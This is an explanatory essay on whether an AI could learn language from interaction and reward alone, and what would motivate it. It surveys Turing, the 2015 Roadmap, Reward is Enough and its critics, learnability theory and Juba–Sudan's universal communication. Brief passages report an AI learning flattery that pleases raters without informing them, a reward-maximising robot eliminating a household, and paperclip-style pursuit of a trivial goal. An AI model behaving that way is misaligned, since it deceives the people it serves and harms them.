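# Whether an AI could learn to communicate with people through interaction alone, and what would motivate it

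## What learning to communicate by interaction alone would mean

An AI that learned to communicate by interaction alone would learn to speak with people by exchanging signals with them and receiving feedback, without earlier training on text or recorded speech. The idea is almost as old as the computer. It raises the questions of whether a capable enough system could learn this way and what would motivate it to do so.

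Suppose a machine can send and receive symbols over a wire. It has no words or grammar, and nothing in its memory connects any string of letters to any object. A person at the other end presses a button whenever she is satisfied with what the machine has sent, and each press raises a counter inside the machine by one. The machine's program can change itself in only one way, by making whatever the machine did shortly before the counter rose more likely in future. At first the machine sends gibberish. The question is whether, after enough of these exchanges, it would be sending English.

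### Three readings of "interaction alone"

The case leaves out what the person sends back along the wire besides button presses. "Interaction alone" means quite different things depending on what we assume they send.

On the strictest reading, the machine learns only from reward. The person either sends no words or sends words the machine cannot learn from. The machine must then produce any English sentence by trial and error before a reward can make that sentence more likely.

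A more generous reading also includes the partner's speech, which the machine can imitate. *Listen, Interact and Talk* (2017) describes a learner that converses with a teacher. The learner imitates the teacher's words, and the teacher's reward adjusts what the learner chooses to say. In the paper's experiments, imitation and reward worked better together than either did alone. Imitation alone falls short because a machine that only copies will answer "what is this?" with "what is this?". A follow-up, *Interactive Language Acquisition with One-shot Visual Concept Learning through a Conversational Game* (2018), compares this with how living learners acquire speech. Babies who cannot hear do not fully develop speech, which suggests that a learner needs something to imitate, and a trained parrot makes a poor conversation partner, which suggests that imitation is not enough.

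On the loosest reading, the machine is already fluent from training on a large amount of text, and interaction with people then adjusts how it talks. Such a machine does not strictly learn by interaction alone, a phrase that fits only machines that learn from reward alone or from reward plus a partner's speech. But today's chatbots were made by the looser method, and they provide much of the evidence on how human feedback changes a machine's language.

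The answer may well depend on what "interaction alone" means. Someone who doubts that an AI could learn a language from button presses alone may still accept that it could learn one from button presses and a talkative partner. And it would be odd to deny that feedback can change how a machine speaks once it already knows a language.

### The training methods in plain words

Reward is a signal about the quality of a learner's behaviour, and reinforcement learning is the process of learning to behave more successfully given that signal. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025) gave these definitions when it presented its Turing Award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who laid the foundations of the field from the 1980s on. In the opening case, the counter is the reward, and a machine that sends "hello" more often because "hello" once raised the counter has learned by reinforcement.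 The learner maximises reward over the long run, so an action that brings no reward now, such as asking a question, can be worthwhile if the answer leads to more reward later.

In next-word prediction, by contrast, a model receives a stretch of existing text and guesses the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model slightly to make the word that came next in the text more likely. Given "she poured the tea into the", a good model assigns a high probability to "cup". This training doesn't require a listener, and it corrects the model at every word, whereas the person with the button gives one press for a whole message, or none.

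In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. A model trained on recipes, court judgments and forum arguments can continue any of them. In preference training, which comes later, people or a second model standing in for them rate the model's replies, and replies with higher ratings receive more reward. If raters prefer short apologies to long ones, the model's apologies get shorter.

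Communicative success means that the listener does or learns what the speaker meant. Someone who asks for the salt and gets it has succeeded, even if the request was ungrammatical. Researchers often study communicative success with a reference game, in which a speaker sends a message to help a listener pick out a target, such as one photograph out of four. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-only version in which the speaker summarises a passage, the listener answers a question from the summary, and the speaker's reward depends on how good the answer is.

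The person in the opening case presses her button when she is satisfied, which isn't always when the learner has communicated successfully. She might press it for flattery that tells her nothing, and not press it for an accurate report of bad news. A learner trained on her button presses would therefore learn to satisfy her, even when that doesn't inform her.

### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could converse well enough to pass for a person. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write such a program by hand. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He likened the child's brain to a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

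Part of the education would use rewards and punishments. The builder would design the machine so that events shortly before a punishment signal became unlikely to recur, and events shortly before a reward signal became more likely to recur. Turing had tried this on one child machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

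Turing also saw the weakness of teaching by rewards and punishments. If the teacher has no other means of communicating, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child who must learn to recite the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow.

The command "I move." has seven characters. With 26 letters, a space and a full stop to choose from, there are 28⁷, or about 13.5 billion, strings of that length. If every yes-or-no answer halved the remaining possibilities, 34 answers would be enough to find the right one. A teacher who rewards only the finished string narrows the possibilities far more slowly, because almost every "no" eliminates only one string.

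Turing's remedy was to add other, "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give the machine orders in some language. The teacher would use reward and punishment to train the machine to obey these orders, and would then need far fewer rewards and punishments. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. The founding proposal in this area therefore included channels besides reward and punishment, and Turing considered and rejected a reward-only version on the same page.

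### The 2015 roadmap

Sixty-five years later, three researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory turned the idea into a syllabus. In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) acknowledged a large debt to Turing but claimed one main difference, that he had assumed people would largely program the child machine, with sixty programmers working for fifty years. That seems to misread Turing. His estimate was for programming the adult mind directly, and he proposed the child machine to avoid that labour, so the two proposals are closer than the *Roadmap* suggests.

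The roadmap describes a simulated world with three parties. The Learner is the machine in training. The Teacher, a scripted program, sets tasks, offers help and gives rewards of +1 or −1. The Environment, also scripted, is a grid of cells containing walls, water and objects such as pears and mugs, and the Learner moves around it by sending typed commands. The Learner receives everything through one input channel as a stream of bits, which it must first learn to divide into characters and words, and replies through one output channel. The Teacher doesn't need to be very intelligent, because it stores a small set of acceptable responses for each task and rewards only an exact match.

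In the roadmap, lessons begin with repetition, first of single characters and then of words. In one sample lesson, the Teacher tells the Learner to give the Environment the order "I move". The Learner first emits "character soup" and earns nothing, even when it sends the soup to the correct address. It then copies the Teacher's whole instruction, which contains the right command, so it moves and earns a reward. On the next attempt, it sends only the command. Because the Learner can copy the Teacher's words from the start, it learns from a partner's speech as well as from reward.

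Later lessons teach the Learner to connect words to the world. The Teacher stops rewarding commands just for being well formed and rewards only those that take effect, so a Learner facing a wall gets no reward for a correct "I move". The Teacher introduces longer phrases by naming what the Learner has just done. After rewarding two moves in a row, it says that this is called moving two times, then asks for it by that name.

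The lesson on asking for help bears most directly on motive. A Learner that wanders at random may take a very long time to find an apple. The Teacher first rewards it for repeating the request "how to find an apple" and following the directions it gets back. The Learner then meets tasks that it could finish by random search but would finish much sooner by asking. Because its objective is average reward over time, finishing sooner leaves more time to earn reward, so it has a reason to ask even without a built-in liking for conversation.

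Mikolov and colleagues expected explicit reward to become rarer as the Learner grew more competent, and perhaps to stop altogether in its "adulthood", when acquired habits such as curiosity would keep it learning. They conceded that a scripted Teacher could teach only a very limited form of natural language, but expected the Learner to extend it quickly once it met real users, and to learn to read and use the Internet. They thought it pointless, and possibly misleading, to put the machine in front of people before it had mastered the basics, which counts against the opening case as it stands. They offered no concrete design for the Learner and knew of no existing technique that met their requirements.

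A follow-up paper, *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017), reduced the interface to one bit in and one bit out at each step, with reward on a separate channel in the early stages. In a typical task, the learner reads the description "AB" and must confirm that the string ABAB fits it. After a mistake, it receives the word "wrong" and the correct answer. Baroni and colleagues conjectured that the methods of the time could not solve such tasks without astronomical numbers of examples.

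GoodAI, a company in Prague, then built a public contest on the same platform. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017) wrote in *General AI Challenge* that the harder tasks were simple for an educated human but "tremendously complex" for an unbiased agent with only sparse reward to learn from. The company's founder, Rosa (2017), reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that there were 13 submissions and no winner, because no agent solved the whole evaluation curriculum.

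That outcome fits the conjecture but is only modest evidence for it. According to GoodAI's *Gradual learning* page, staff tested only eight agents, and a scrambler they added to encourage general solutions made the evaluation significantly harder. One of the four finalists was a hobbyist who worked on his entry in the evenings and at weekends. The tasks also did not require processing natural language, so failure at them is at best indirect evidence about learning to speak.

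### How language models became fluent

Machines did become fluent within a few years, but by a different method. ACM describes ChatGPT as trained in two phases, only the second of which uses human feedback. This order is now standard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, then refine it with reinforcement learning and other techniques. Developers of language models thus reversed the roadmap's sequence, in which a Learner would converse first and read later, with the statistics of large text collections as a bonus once it could read.

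Language models learn from text before they learn from conversation, and they take in far more words than children do. Stöpler and colleagues estimate that a large model trains on about 10 trillion words, while most children encounter no more than 100 million by the age of twelve, a hundred thousand times fewer. They suggest that interaction may account for part of the gap. It may, but children also see and touch the things people talk to them about, so the ratio alone can't show how much of their advantage comes from conversation. The success of language models shows that a system can become fluent without learning from conversation first, but it leaves open whether conversation would have been enough.

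### Capacity and motive

Language models also show that the ability to use language can exist without any reason to use it. A model that has only been pretrained has learned only to predict the next token in text that somebody else wrote, and as Stöpler and colleagues point out, it derives no utility from communication. Nothing in its training depends on anyone understanding it. A newborn, by contrast, has urgent reasons to communicate but no words yet.

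So whether an AI can learn to communicate and why it would do so are separate questions. In the opening case, pressing the button is supposed to both teach the AI and give it its only reason to learn. Mikolov and colleagues designed their Learner this way, so that users directly control its motivation through reward.

There are four views on whether an AI could learn to communicate this way. Defenders of the reward-is-enough hypothesis think a capable learner will acquire language from interaction because language helps it earn more reward. Others point to how strangers with no common language manage to understand each other, and argue that two parties can work out a language as long as they can check whether each message succeeded. Defenders of pretraining reply that a language is a set of conventions that a learner must first take in from its speakers, and that feedback can only refine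 what it has learned. A fourth group focuses mainly on motive, and argues that a learner without a built-in interest in people would have no reason to pay attention to them long enough to learn how they talk.

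## The view that reward from interaction is enough

Four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed in *Reward is enough* that the pursuit of reward can explain all the abilities people associate with intelligence, including language (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). Richard Sutton was one of the four. Another, David Silver, had played a central part in AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi from a reward of +1 for each win and −1 for each loss.

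### What the hypothesis claims

Silver and colleagues divide the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time t the agent receives an observation Oₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. The choice may depend on everything that the agent has observed and done so far, which they call its history:

Hₜ = O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ

Aₜ = α(Hₜ)

The agent is the function α, a rule that turns histories into actions. Given the history Hₜ and the action Aₜ, the environment produces the next observation, Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), where ηₜ stands for chance. The environment may include people. A person's remark is then an observation and the agent's answer is an action, just as seeing a cup is an observation and picking it up is an action.

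One observation, the reward Rₜ, is a single number (a scalar) that measures progress towards the goal at that moment. The agent's objective is to maximise the sum or average of these numbers. A person can supply the reward through a thumbs-up, a questionnaire or an utterance in ordinary language, so the woman with the button fits these definitions.

The hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by such an agent. Silver and colleagues mean that an ability will appear even though nobody rewards it, because it helps to earn a reward for something else. This is much stronger than the truism that a good enough learner will pick up a behaviour if that very behaviour is rewarded, as in their example of a reward for each syntactically correct sentence. If the woman presses her button whenever she sees good English, and the machine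 ends up writing good English, that gives the hypothesis very little support. The hypothesis would gain more support if she pressed the button only for something else, such as a clean kitchen, and the machine still started to talk.

### From a clean kitchen to conversation

Silver and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, which a person might judge by inspecting the kitchen occasionally. To maximise this reward, the robot must tell dirty utensils from clean ones, handle them and remember where they are. They say it also needs language "to predict future mess from dialogue", and enough social intelligence to get young children to make less mess. For example, if someone says on Thursday that the children will be baking on Saturday, the robot can expect a mess that it could not have predicted from its cameras.

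On this view, the reward the robot can earn depends partly on what people do. People say what they are going to do, and they sometimes change their plans when asked. A robot that understands and produces speech can therefore foresee and prevent messes that a robot without speech can't, and so earn more reward. Earning the most possible reward requires using every means that adds to the total, including speech.

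Language can help an agent gain reward in many settings. An agent that understands a shouted "danger" can avoid harm, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog saves itself a walk. Silver and colleagues grant that next-word prediction has brought great progress with language, but they doubt that it is sufficient. People combine speech with gestures and other actions, such as carrying an awkward object together. They also talk to get results, as when a salesperson learns which phrases sell. And sometimes they need language for a situation that no existing text covers, such as a new disease.

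On this view, an AI would talk because talking brings it reward. Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards may lead to intelligence. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this really well, it may need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps build a pebble-collecting corporation. An agent rewarded for something else, such as long battery life, might need much the same abilities.

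Silver and colleagues expect intelligence "in some form" to emerge whatever the details of the environment, but this claim is weaker for language than for intelligence in general. They raise the question of which environment would produce the best natural language, then set it aside because they are interested in the objective that could produce intelligence of any form. An agent that collects pebbles on an empty beach could learn a lot about tides without learning a word. Whether an agent learns language therefore depends heavily on whether there are people in its environment and whether those people control something it needs.

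### An optimal agent and a learner

The argument so far concerns an agent that already maximises reward, and does not explain how an agent would become one. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is "agnostic to the nature of the agent", but they separately conjecture that powerful reinforcement learners in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. They offer no guarantee about how much experience the learners would need, and they admit that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

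An agent may never learn to understand speech, even if understanding it would earn the most reward. Suppose a kitchen robot earns 95 points a day if it ignores speech and 97 if it understands speech well. With a vocabulary of a dozen words it earns 94, because it keeps stopping to listen and often misunderstands. The optimal robot understands speech, but a learner that keeps only the changes that raise its score will stay at 95. Practical algorithms do explore, so they might get past the drop in score, but the reward for doing so is only two points.

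Now suppose that the household stores its cleaning supplies in locked cupboards and opens them only on request. A robot without speech earns 10 points, a robot that can say "soap" earns 30, and each further word adds a little more, so a learner can reach the best behaviour through small improvements. An optimal robot would talk in both houses, but the conjecture is far more plausible in the second, because a learner there is rewarded for even a little language. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni tried to arrange this with their syllabus.

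A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn what lions do. Silver and colleagues concede that no agent can acquire such innate knowledge from experience, since it has to be there beforehand. Designers would have to supply it to machines, as evolution does to animals. Silver and colleagues expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer and lives longer. That seems reasonable for knowledge of polar bears and glaciers, their examples of things an agent might or might not encounter. They disagree with people who think a language learner needs a lot of innate knowledge, in large part over whether it also holds for grammar.

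"Reward is enough" responds to the worry that reward carries too little information by saying that an effective agent may use other signals from its experience to help it maximise reward. It can learn to predict both its future reward and its observations. It can also watch other agents, as a baby watches its mother. The paper's claim is therefore that reward is enough as a goal, though the learner can also get information from other sources.

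Turing's objection to teaching by rewards and punishments alone doesn't apply to a robot that also learns by predicting what people in the kitchen will say next. But this makes the hypothesis less distinctive, because the robot is then doing a small amount of next-word prediction. The remaining difference from a language model is that the robot predicts words in order to keep the kitchen clean.

### What learnability theory adds

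Learnability theory gives some mathematical support for the idea that a learner gains more from taking part in a conversation than from overhearing one. The theory treats a language as a set of strings, and learning as working out which set it is.

In *Language Identification in the Limit*, Gold (1967) considered a learner that receives examples one at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right language. Suppose the possible languages differ only in how many times a speaker may put "very" before "good". The limit is one in the first language, two in the second, and so on, and one further language has no limit. The learner hears only correct phrases. If it guesses "no limit" when the limit is three, it will never hear a phrase that shows the guess is wrong, because every phrase allowed under a limit of three is also allowed under no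 limit. If it always guesses that the limit is the longest run it has heard so far, it will never settle when there is no limit. No other strategy works for all of these languages either. Gold proved that a learner given only positive examples, meaning correct ones, can't identify every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

A partner who can reject phrases removes the difficulty. The learner assumes there is no limit on phrase length and tries longer and longer phrases until the partner rejects one, which reveals the limit. Gold showed that a learner who can check whether any given string belongs to the language can identify a very large range of languages, including all the regular ones, but he put no bound on how long this would take.

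Language models learn a great deal of English from text. Gold's result doesn't rule this out, because he required the learner to identify the language exactly, however unhelpful the order of the examples. A model that estimates probabilities doesn't have to be exactly right, and it can treat the long absence of a phrase as evidence against it. Still, a learner can find out at once from a refusal what it would learn slowly or never from overheard speech.

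Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that a learner can identify a regular language quickly by questioning a teacher. A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states can recognise. The learner can ask whether a particular string belongs to the language, or propose a complete conjecture about the language. If the conjecture is wrong, the teacher replies with a counterexample, a string that the conjecture misclassifies. Angluin's algorithm finds the smallest correct machine in time that grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. For a machine with n states, it needs at most n conjectures.

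In a simple example, the only signal is a beep, and the teacher accepts a message if its number of beeps is a multiple of three, counting silence as zero.

1. The learner asks about zero beeps, one beep and two beeps, and hears yes, no, no.
2. One beep and two beeps got the same answer, so the learner treats them as the same state. It conjectures that the teacher accepts only silence.
3. The teacher replies with a counterexample, three beeps.
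4. The learner can now see that one beep and two beeps are different states, because a further beep turns two into an acceptable message but doesn't do so for one.
5. It asks about four and five beeps, hears no both times, and conjectures a machine with three states that goes round in a circle. This is correct.

The learner needed yes-or-no answers about five strings, plus one counterexample, to master a language with infinitely many messages.

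The learner succeeds mostly because of the counterexample. If it can ask only about single strings, and the teacher accepts just one long password, the learner may have to try nearly every candidate, like Turing's pupil with a reward-only teacher. In the beep game, the counterexample was a message in the teacher's own language rather than a reward. Angluin's theorem therefore supports learning from reward together with a partner's speech, but not from reward alone.

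English is much more complex than a language of beeps. In "the cheese the rat the cat chased ate was stale", each noun needs a matching verb later in the sentence. Chomsky argued in the 1950s that no finite-state machine can handle grammars that allow unlimited nesting of this kind. People rarely nest more than two or three clauses, so a finite-state machine might approximate what they actually say. But it would need an enormous number of states, and learning it would take enormously long even if the running time grew only polynomially with that number. People also can't do everything Angluin's teacher does, because nobody can inspect a learner's whole grammar and point to a mistake. However, Angluin showed that randomly drawn test strings can replace this inspection if the learner only needs to be probably approximately correct.

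The deeper limit is that both theorems concern only which strings belong to a language, not what they mean. A learner could meet Gold's and Angluin's criteria and know that "the salt is on the table" is well formed without knowing that it is about salt.

### Objections to the hypothesis

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) first rejects the claim that the kitchen robot must develop perception, language and other abilities in order to maximise cleanliness. The robot could instead destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, a designer would have to build in constraints beforehand, because a robot can't sensibly learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

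This argument against the emergence of intelligence is weaker than it looks, because a robot that can get rid of a whole household has presumably learned to perceive, plan and handle objects well. But it is a good argument against the claim about language, because a robot without a family has no dialogue from which to predict mess. If speech is only a means, the robot will use it only while it works better than the alternatives, and a more capable robot has more alternatives. Silver and colleagues could answer that cooperation with people is usually the best way to get things done. That is often true, but it depends on the environment and doesn't follow from maximising reward.

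Glukhov also describes the hypothesis as a revival of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour, including speech, by a history of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had tried to pre-empt this comparison by noting that their agents can build and use internal states. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists allowed for internal states but gave them a secondary role. He is right that the hypothesis closely resembles behaviourism. But a learner that builds a model of the kitchen and plans with it is doing the inner work that behaviourism left out, according to Glukhov's own account of why behaviourism declined.

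Glukhov says that a single reward can't explain why capuchin monkeys give false alarm calls to steal food, because nobody can weigh the monkey's gain against the harm to the group. But the monkey doesn't need to weigh them. A false call that wins food is what one would expect from an agent that maximises its own reward, and Silver and colleagues expected bluffing. Glukhov's stronger examples are literature and philosophy, which people may make great sacrifices to produce for no clear reward. However, an AI could learn to communicate with people without writing novels, so this objection applies more to "language in its full richness" than to the ability to hold a conversation.

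Another group of critics objects to representing reward as a single number, or scalar. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), they first establish from the text that Silver and colleagues do mean a scalar. An animal, for example, has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and social norms. Their 2023 summary, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues), recommends vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. Silver and colleagues reply that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of such objectives, and Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighting limits which solutions an agent can find.

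An invented example from conversation shows why. Score each message from 0 to 10 for clarity and for brevity.

| Message | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Full technical description | 10 | 0 |
| Grunt | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary sentence | 4 | 4 |

Let the reward be w × clarity + (1 − w) × brevity, for some weight w between 0 and 1. The ordinary sentence always scores 4. The lecture scores 10w and the grunt scores 10(1 − w), so at least one of them always scores 5 or more. So no weight will lead the agent to choose the ordinary sentence, although many people would prefer it to the other two.

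A different scalar reward does favor the ordinary sentence. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, that sentence gets 4 and its rivals get 0. The problem therefore comes from adding the objectives with fixed weights, and a designer who already knows the right formula can avoid it. Vamplew and colleagues argue that specifying the separate objectives is usually easier than finding that formula. They accept that an agent with a scalar reward might in theory develop internal signals for several objectives, but consider it more practical to build them in. This is a reasonable point about engineering, but it does little to weaken the case for learning to talk, because a person who gives a thumbs-up has already combined everything she cares about into the one signal the learner receives.

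Vamplew and colleagues also object on safety grounds. An agent that stops at nothing to collect pebbles resembles the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment in which a machine consumes the world in pursuit of a trivial goal. They find it worrying that a paper calling for general AI doesn't discuss this. The pebble collector would learn to speak to people, but its motive would be to get pebbles from them.

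### The era of experience

Four years later, Silver and Sutton made a more practical proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that training on human data is approaching its limits and that AI systems will increasingly learn from long streams of their own experience. They cite neither Glukhov nor Vamplew, but parts of the proposal read like answers to them.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people can supply reward. In prejudgement, an expert rates a cake recipe before anyone has baked the cake. A grounded reward comes from the consequences, as when somebody eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. Silver and Sutton argue that with prejudgement the agent can never discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises. Similarly, a rater who judges that an explanation sounds clear has prejudged it,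 whereas a reward based on whether the pupil then passes the exam is grounded. Silver and Sutton's own example for a language tutor is the learner's exam results.

Silver and Sutton also make the reward adjustable. They sketch a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction would correct the combination over time. This partly answers the complaint about fixed weights while keeping the reward scalar. Silver and Sutton hope that signs of human concern would lead to a change of reward long before an agent had used up the Earth to make paperclips, but they admit there is no guarantee.

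On language, the 2025 paper is more moderate than its title suggests, because its argument doesn't require a system to learn English from nothing. Its leading example of experiential learning is AlphaProof, a program that generated a hundred million formal proofs, but only after being exposed to about a hundred thousand written by people. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton observe that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience.

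Sutton and Silver have both since spoken more sharply about language models. The National University of Singapore's NUS News reports that Sutton predicts people will come to see them as a "momentary fixation of the world". In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, about the company they founded to build continually learning agents, Sutton says language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine the knowledge humans already have doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn for itself.

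Silver has also founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, based on his view. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was leaving DeepMind to start it in London, and in September Fortune (2026) described it as committed to reinforcement learning as its route to superintelligence. Its investors make stronger claims than either paper. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, promise "No pre-training. No imitation." and list language first among the inventions the system might rediscover. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* likewise describes a system that discovers all knowledge without relying on human data.

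These hopes come from people with money in the company, and they involve a harder task than the one Silver and colleagues set in 2021. The earlier agent could listen to the people around it and copy them. An agent without human data or imitation might still invent some language if its world contained other agents worth talking to, but it would have no way to learn that people call a cup a "cup".

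## The view that strangers can work out a language when they can check success

A traveller who doesn't know the local word for "cup" can try words on a shopkeeper until he hands her one. She can do this without an interpreter as long as the shopkeeper is willing to help and she can see when she has the cup. A few theoretical computer scientists have formalized this idea. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) asked whether two intelligent beings can communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. Their example is an extraterrestrial, Alice, who contacts a human, Bob, by radio. They were also motivated by a practical problem, which is that a computer can't use a new printer until someone who knows both machines supplies a driver. They wanted to know whether the machines could work together without that third party.

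### What the learner wants from the exchange

Juba and Sudan think it is too demanding to say that Bob understands Alice only if he takes each of her sentences to mean what a competent interpreter would tell him it means. Suppose an interpreter gives them both correct dictionaries, except that he swaps the words in certain symmetrical pairs. When Alice says "left", Bob understands "right", and when she says "clockwise", he understands "counter-clockwise". If the swap is consistent, they can talk for years and both find the conversation sensible.

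Juba and Sudan therefore count an exchange as successful if the parties can't tell it from a successful one. They don't want to take this to an extreme, because Bob also can't tell one silent Alice from another, and silence isn't a success. So they first ask what Bob wants from the conversation, since his goal determines which misunderstandings matter, and he finds those by pursuing it. The swap does no harm if he wants a theorem about whole numbers, but if he wants directions to the station, it sends him the wrong way, and he discovers the mistake when he doesn't get there.

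The goal also gives Bob his motive. Sudan (2009) wrote in his lecture slides, *Universal Semantic Communication*: "Communicating is painful. There must be some compensating gain." The gain may be control over something Alice can affect, or knowledge. The mathematics starts with a learner that already has such a goal and can't reach it alone, like the kitchen robot whose household locks up the cleaning supplies.

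### Helpful partners and universal learners

Juba and Sudan began with one kind of gain, the answers to hard yes-or-no questions. Bob is a computer that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that his number of steps can't exceed some fixed power of the question's length. Alice has no such limit, but Bob doesn't know her language.

Alice counts as helpful if at least one possible Bob could get correct answers from her at least two-thirds of the time, whatever messages she had exchanged beforehand. The condition about earlier messages excludes an Alice who secretly tosses a coin before each reply and reverses her answer on heads. A Bob who happened to have a list of her tosses could decode her answers, but the list would be useless if the conversation had started at a different point in the sequence.

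Juba and Sudan call Bob universal if he gets correct answers from every helpful Alice without knowing in advance which one he is talking to. He must also check what Alice tells him, so that no Alice, helpful or not, leads him to a wrong answer more than a third of the time.

Their main theorem is that a universal Bob exists for every PSPACE-complete problem. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's length, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, in that a fast program can translate any problem in the set into any one of them. One example is deciding, for a board of any size, who wins from a given position in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that a fast computer can't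 solve such problems alone. If they are right, Bob can get answers from a stranger that he couldn't have worked out himself, although the two never agreed on what any word means.

### How Bob finds an interpretation

Factoring is an easier problem than Hex and illustrates the idea. Suppose Bob wants the factors of 8,633. He has a list of ways to put the question to Alice and to read her pulses as numbers. She replies with a burst of pulses. One reading gives 41 and 200, which multiply to 8,200, so he rejects it. A later reading gives 89 and 97, which multiply to 8,633. He now has the factors and some evidence that he is reading her correctly.

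Bob can't check a claim about Hex by multiplying two numbers, because a full proof that Black wins would have to cover every possible reply by White. But by the early 1990s computer scientists had shown that a fast computer can check any claim in PSPACE through an interactive proof. The computer turns the claim into algebra and asks a more powerful party a series of partly random questions. That party can give answers that pass if the claim is true, but if the claim is false, any answers it gives will probably fail, however clever they are. Bob uses this method to check claims about Hex.

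1. He takes the next candidate from a list of all possible interpreters. An interpreter is a program that turns his questions into messages for Alice and turns her messages into answers. He sets it a time limit and guesses that Black wins, or that White does.
2. He cross-examines Alice about the guess. Finding the best answer to each of his questions is itself a problem in PSPACE, so he can translate the question into one about a Hex position, and he uses the interpreter to put it to her.
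3. If the guess survives most of many repeated cross-examinations, he announces it.
4. If it doesn't, he moves on to the next combination, and later returns to earlier interpreters with a longer time limit.

If Alice is helpful, at least one interpreter works with her, and Bob will eventually reach it because his list contains every program. Until then, bad interpreters slow him down but almost never lead him to a wrong answer, because a false claim fails the cross-examination even when the replies are garbled.

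If Bob understood and trusted an all-powerful Alice, he could learn the answer to any yes-or-no question. Juba and Sudan show that without a common language, he is limited to problems in PSPACE. For any problem outside PSPACE and any Bob, there is a helpful Alice with whom he gets a wrong answer. She misleads him on every question he asks, but she would answer truthfully if he began with a run of zeros longer than any question he is going to send. She counts as helpful because another Bob, who did begin with those zeros, would learn the truth from her. Few people will ever need an answer from outside PSPACE, so the result matters less as a practical limit than as a reason not to rely on a stranger's answers further than one can check them.

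Juba and Sudan do not conclude that Bob has learned Alice's language. In his slides, Sudan answers that question with "formally" no and "functionally" yes. Bob may have found an interpreter that works only for Hex. By the same reasoning, an AI that only wanted cups from shopkeepers would learn only enough of the language to get them. To learn the rest, it would need goals that depend on tense, negation and tact.

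### What the search costs

If the shortest interpreter that works is k bits long, Bob may have to try nearly all 2ᵏ strings of that length. At one trial a minute, the search takes up to 17 hours for 10 bits, two years for 20 bits, and about two million years for 40 bits, which is the length of five typed characters.

Juba and Sudan prove that no method avoids this slowdown in general, provided that some problems in PSPACE have no fast algorithm. They imagine a family of Alices, each of whom sends blank replies unless Bob's message begins with her own k-bit password. Each Alice is helpful to somebody. But Bob learns from a blank reply only that one password was wrong, so he has to try them one after another.

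Sudan listed the main criticisms of the work, including that enumerating interpreters is too slow and that hardly anyone wants to talk to a partner to solve PSPACE-complete problems. The later work addresses both of these.

### Sensing

Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended the argument from hard computations to goals of every kind, such as printing a page or deciding from a foreign weather report whether to take an umbrella. Their model includes a referee, a mathematical rule that determines from the state of the world whether the learner has reached its goal. The learner usually can't observe everything the referee uses, so it needs sensing, a test it can compute from its own observations that indicates whether its current way of communicating is working.

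A useful test is both safe and viable. It is safe if it gives a negative result, perhaps after a delay, whenever the exchange is failing. It is viable with a given partner if some way of communicating with that partner keeps the result positive. *Compatibility among Diversity* (Juba, 2013) gives two examples of useless tests, one that is always positive and so viable but unsafe, and one that is always negative and so safe but not viable. For a computer with a camera, looking at the printed page is both safe and viable.

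Goldreich and colleagues prove that a learner with a safe and viable test can reach its goal with every partner in a set of helpful ones, without knowing which one it has met. In their "try and check" method, the learner keeps to one way of communicating until the test turns negative, then switches to the next. Bob's cross-examination was one example of such a test. The partner no longer has to be cleverer than the learner, and may only have access to something the learner can't reach, as a printer has access to paper.

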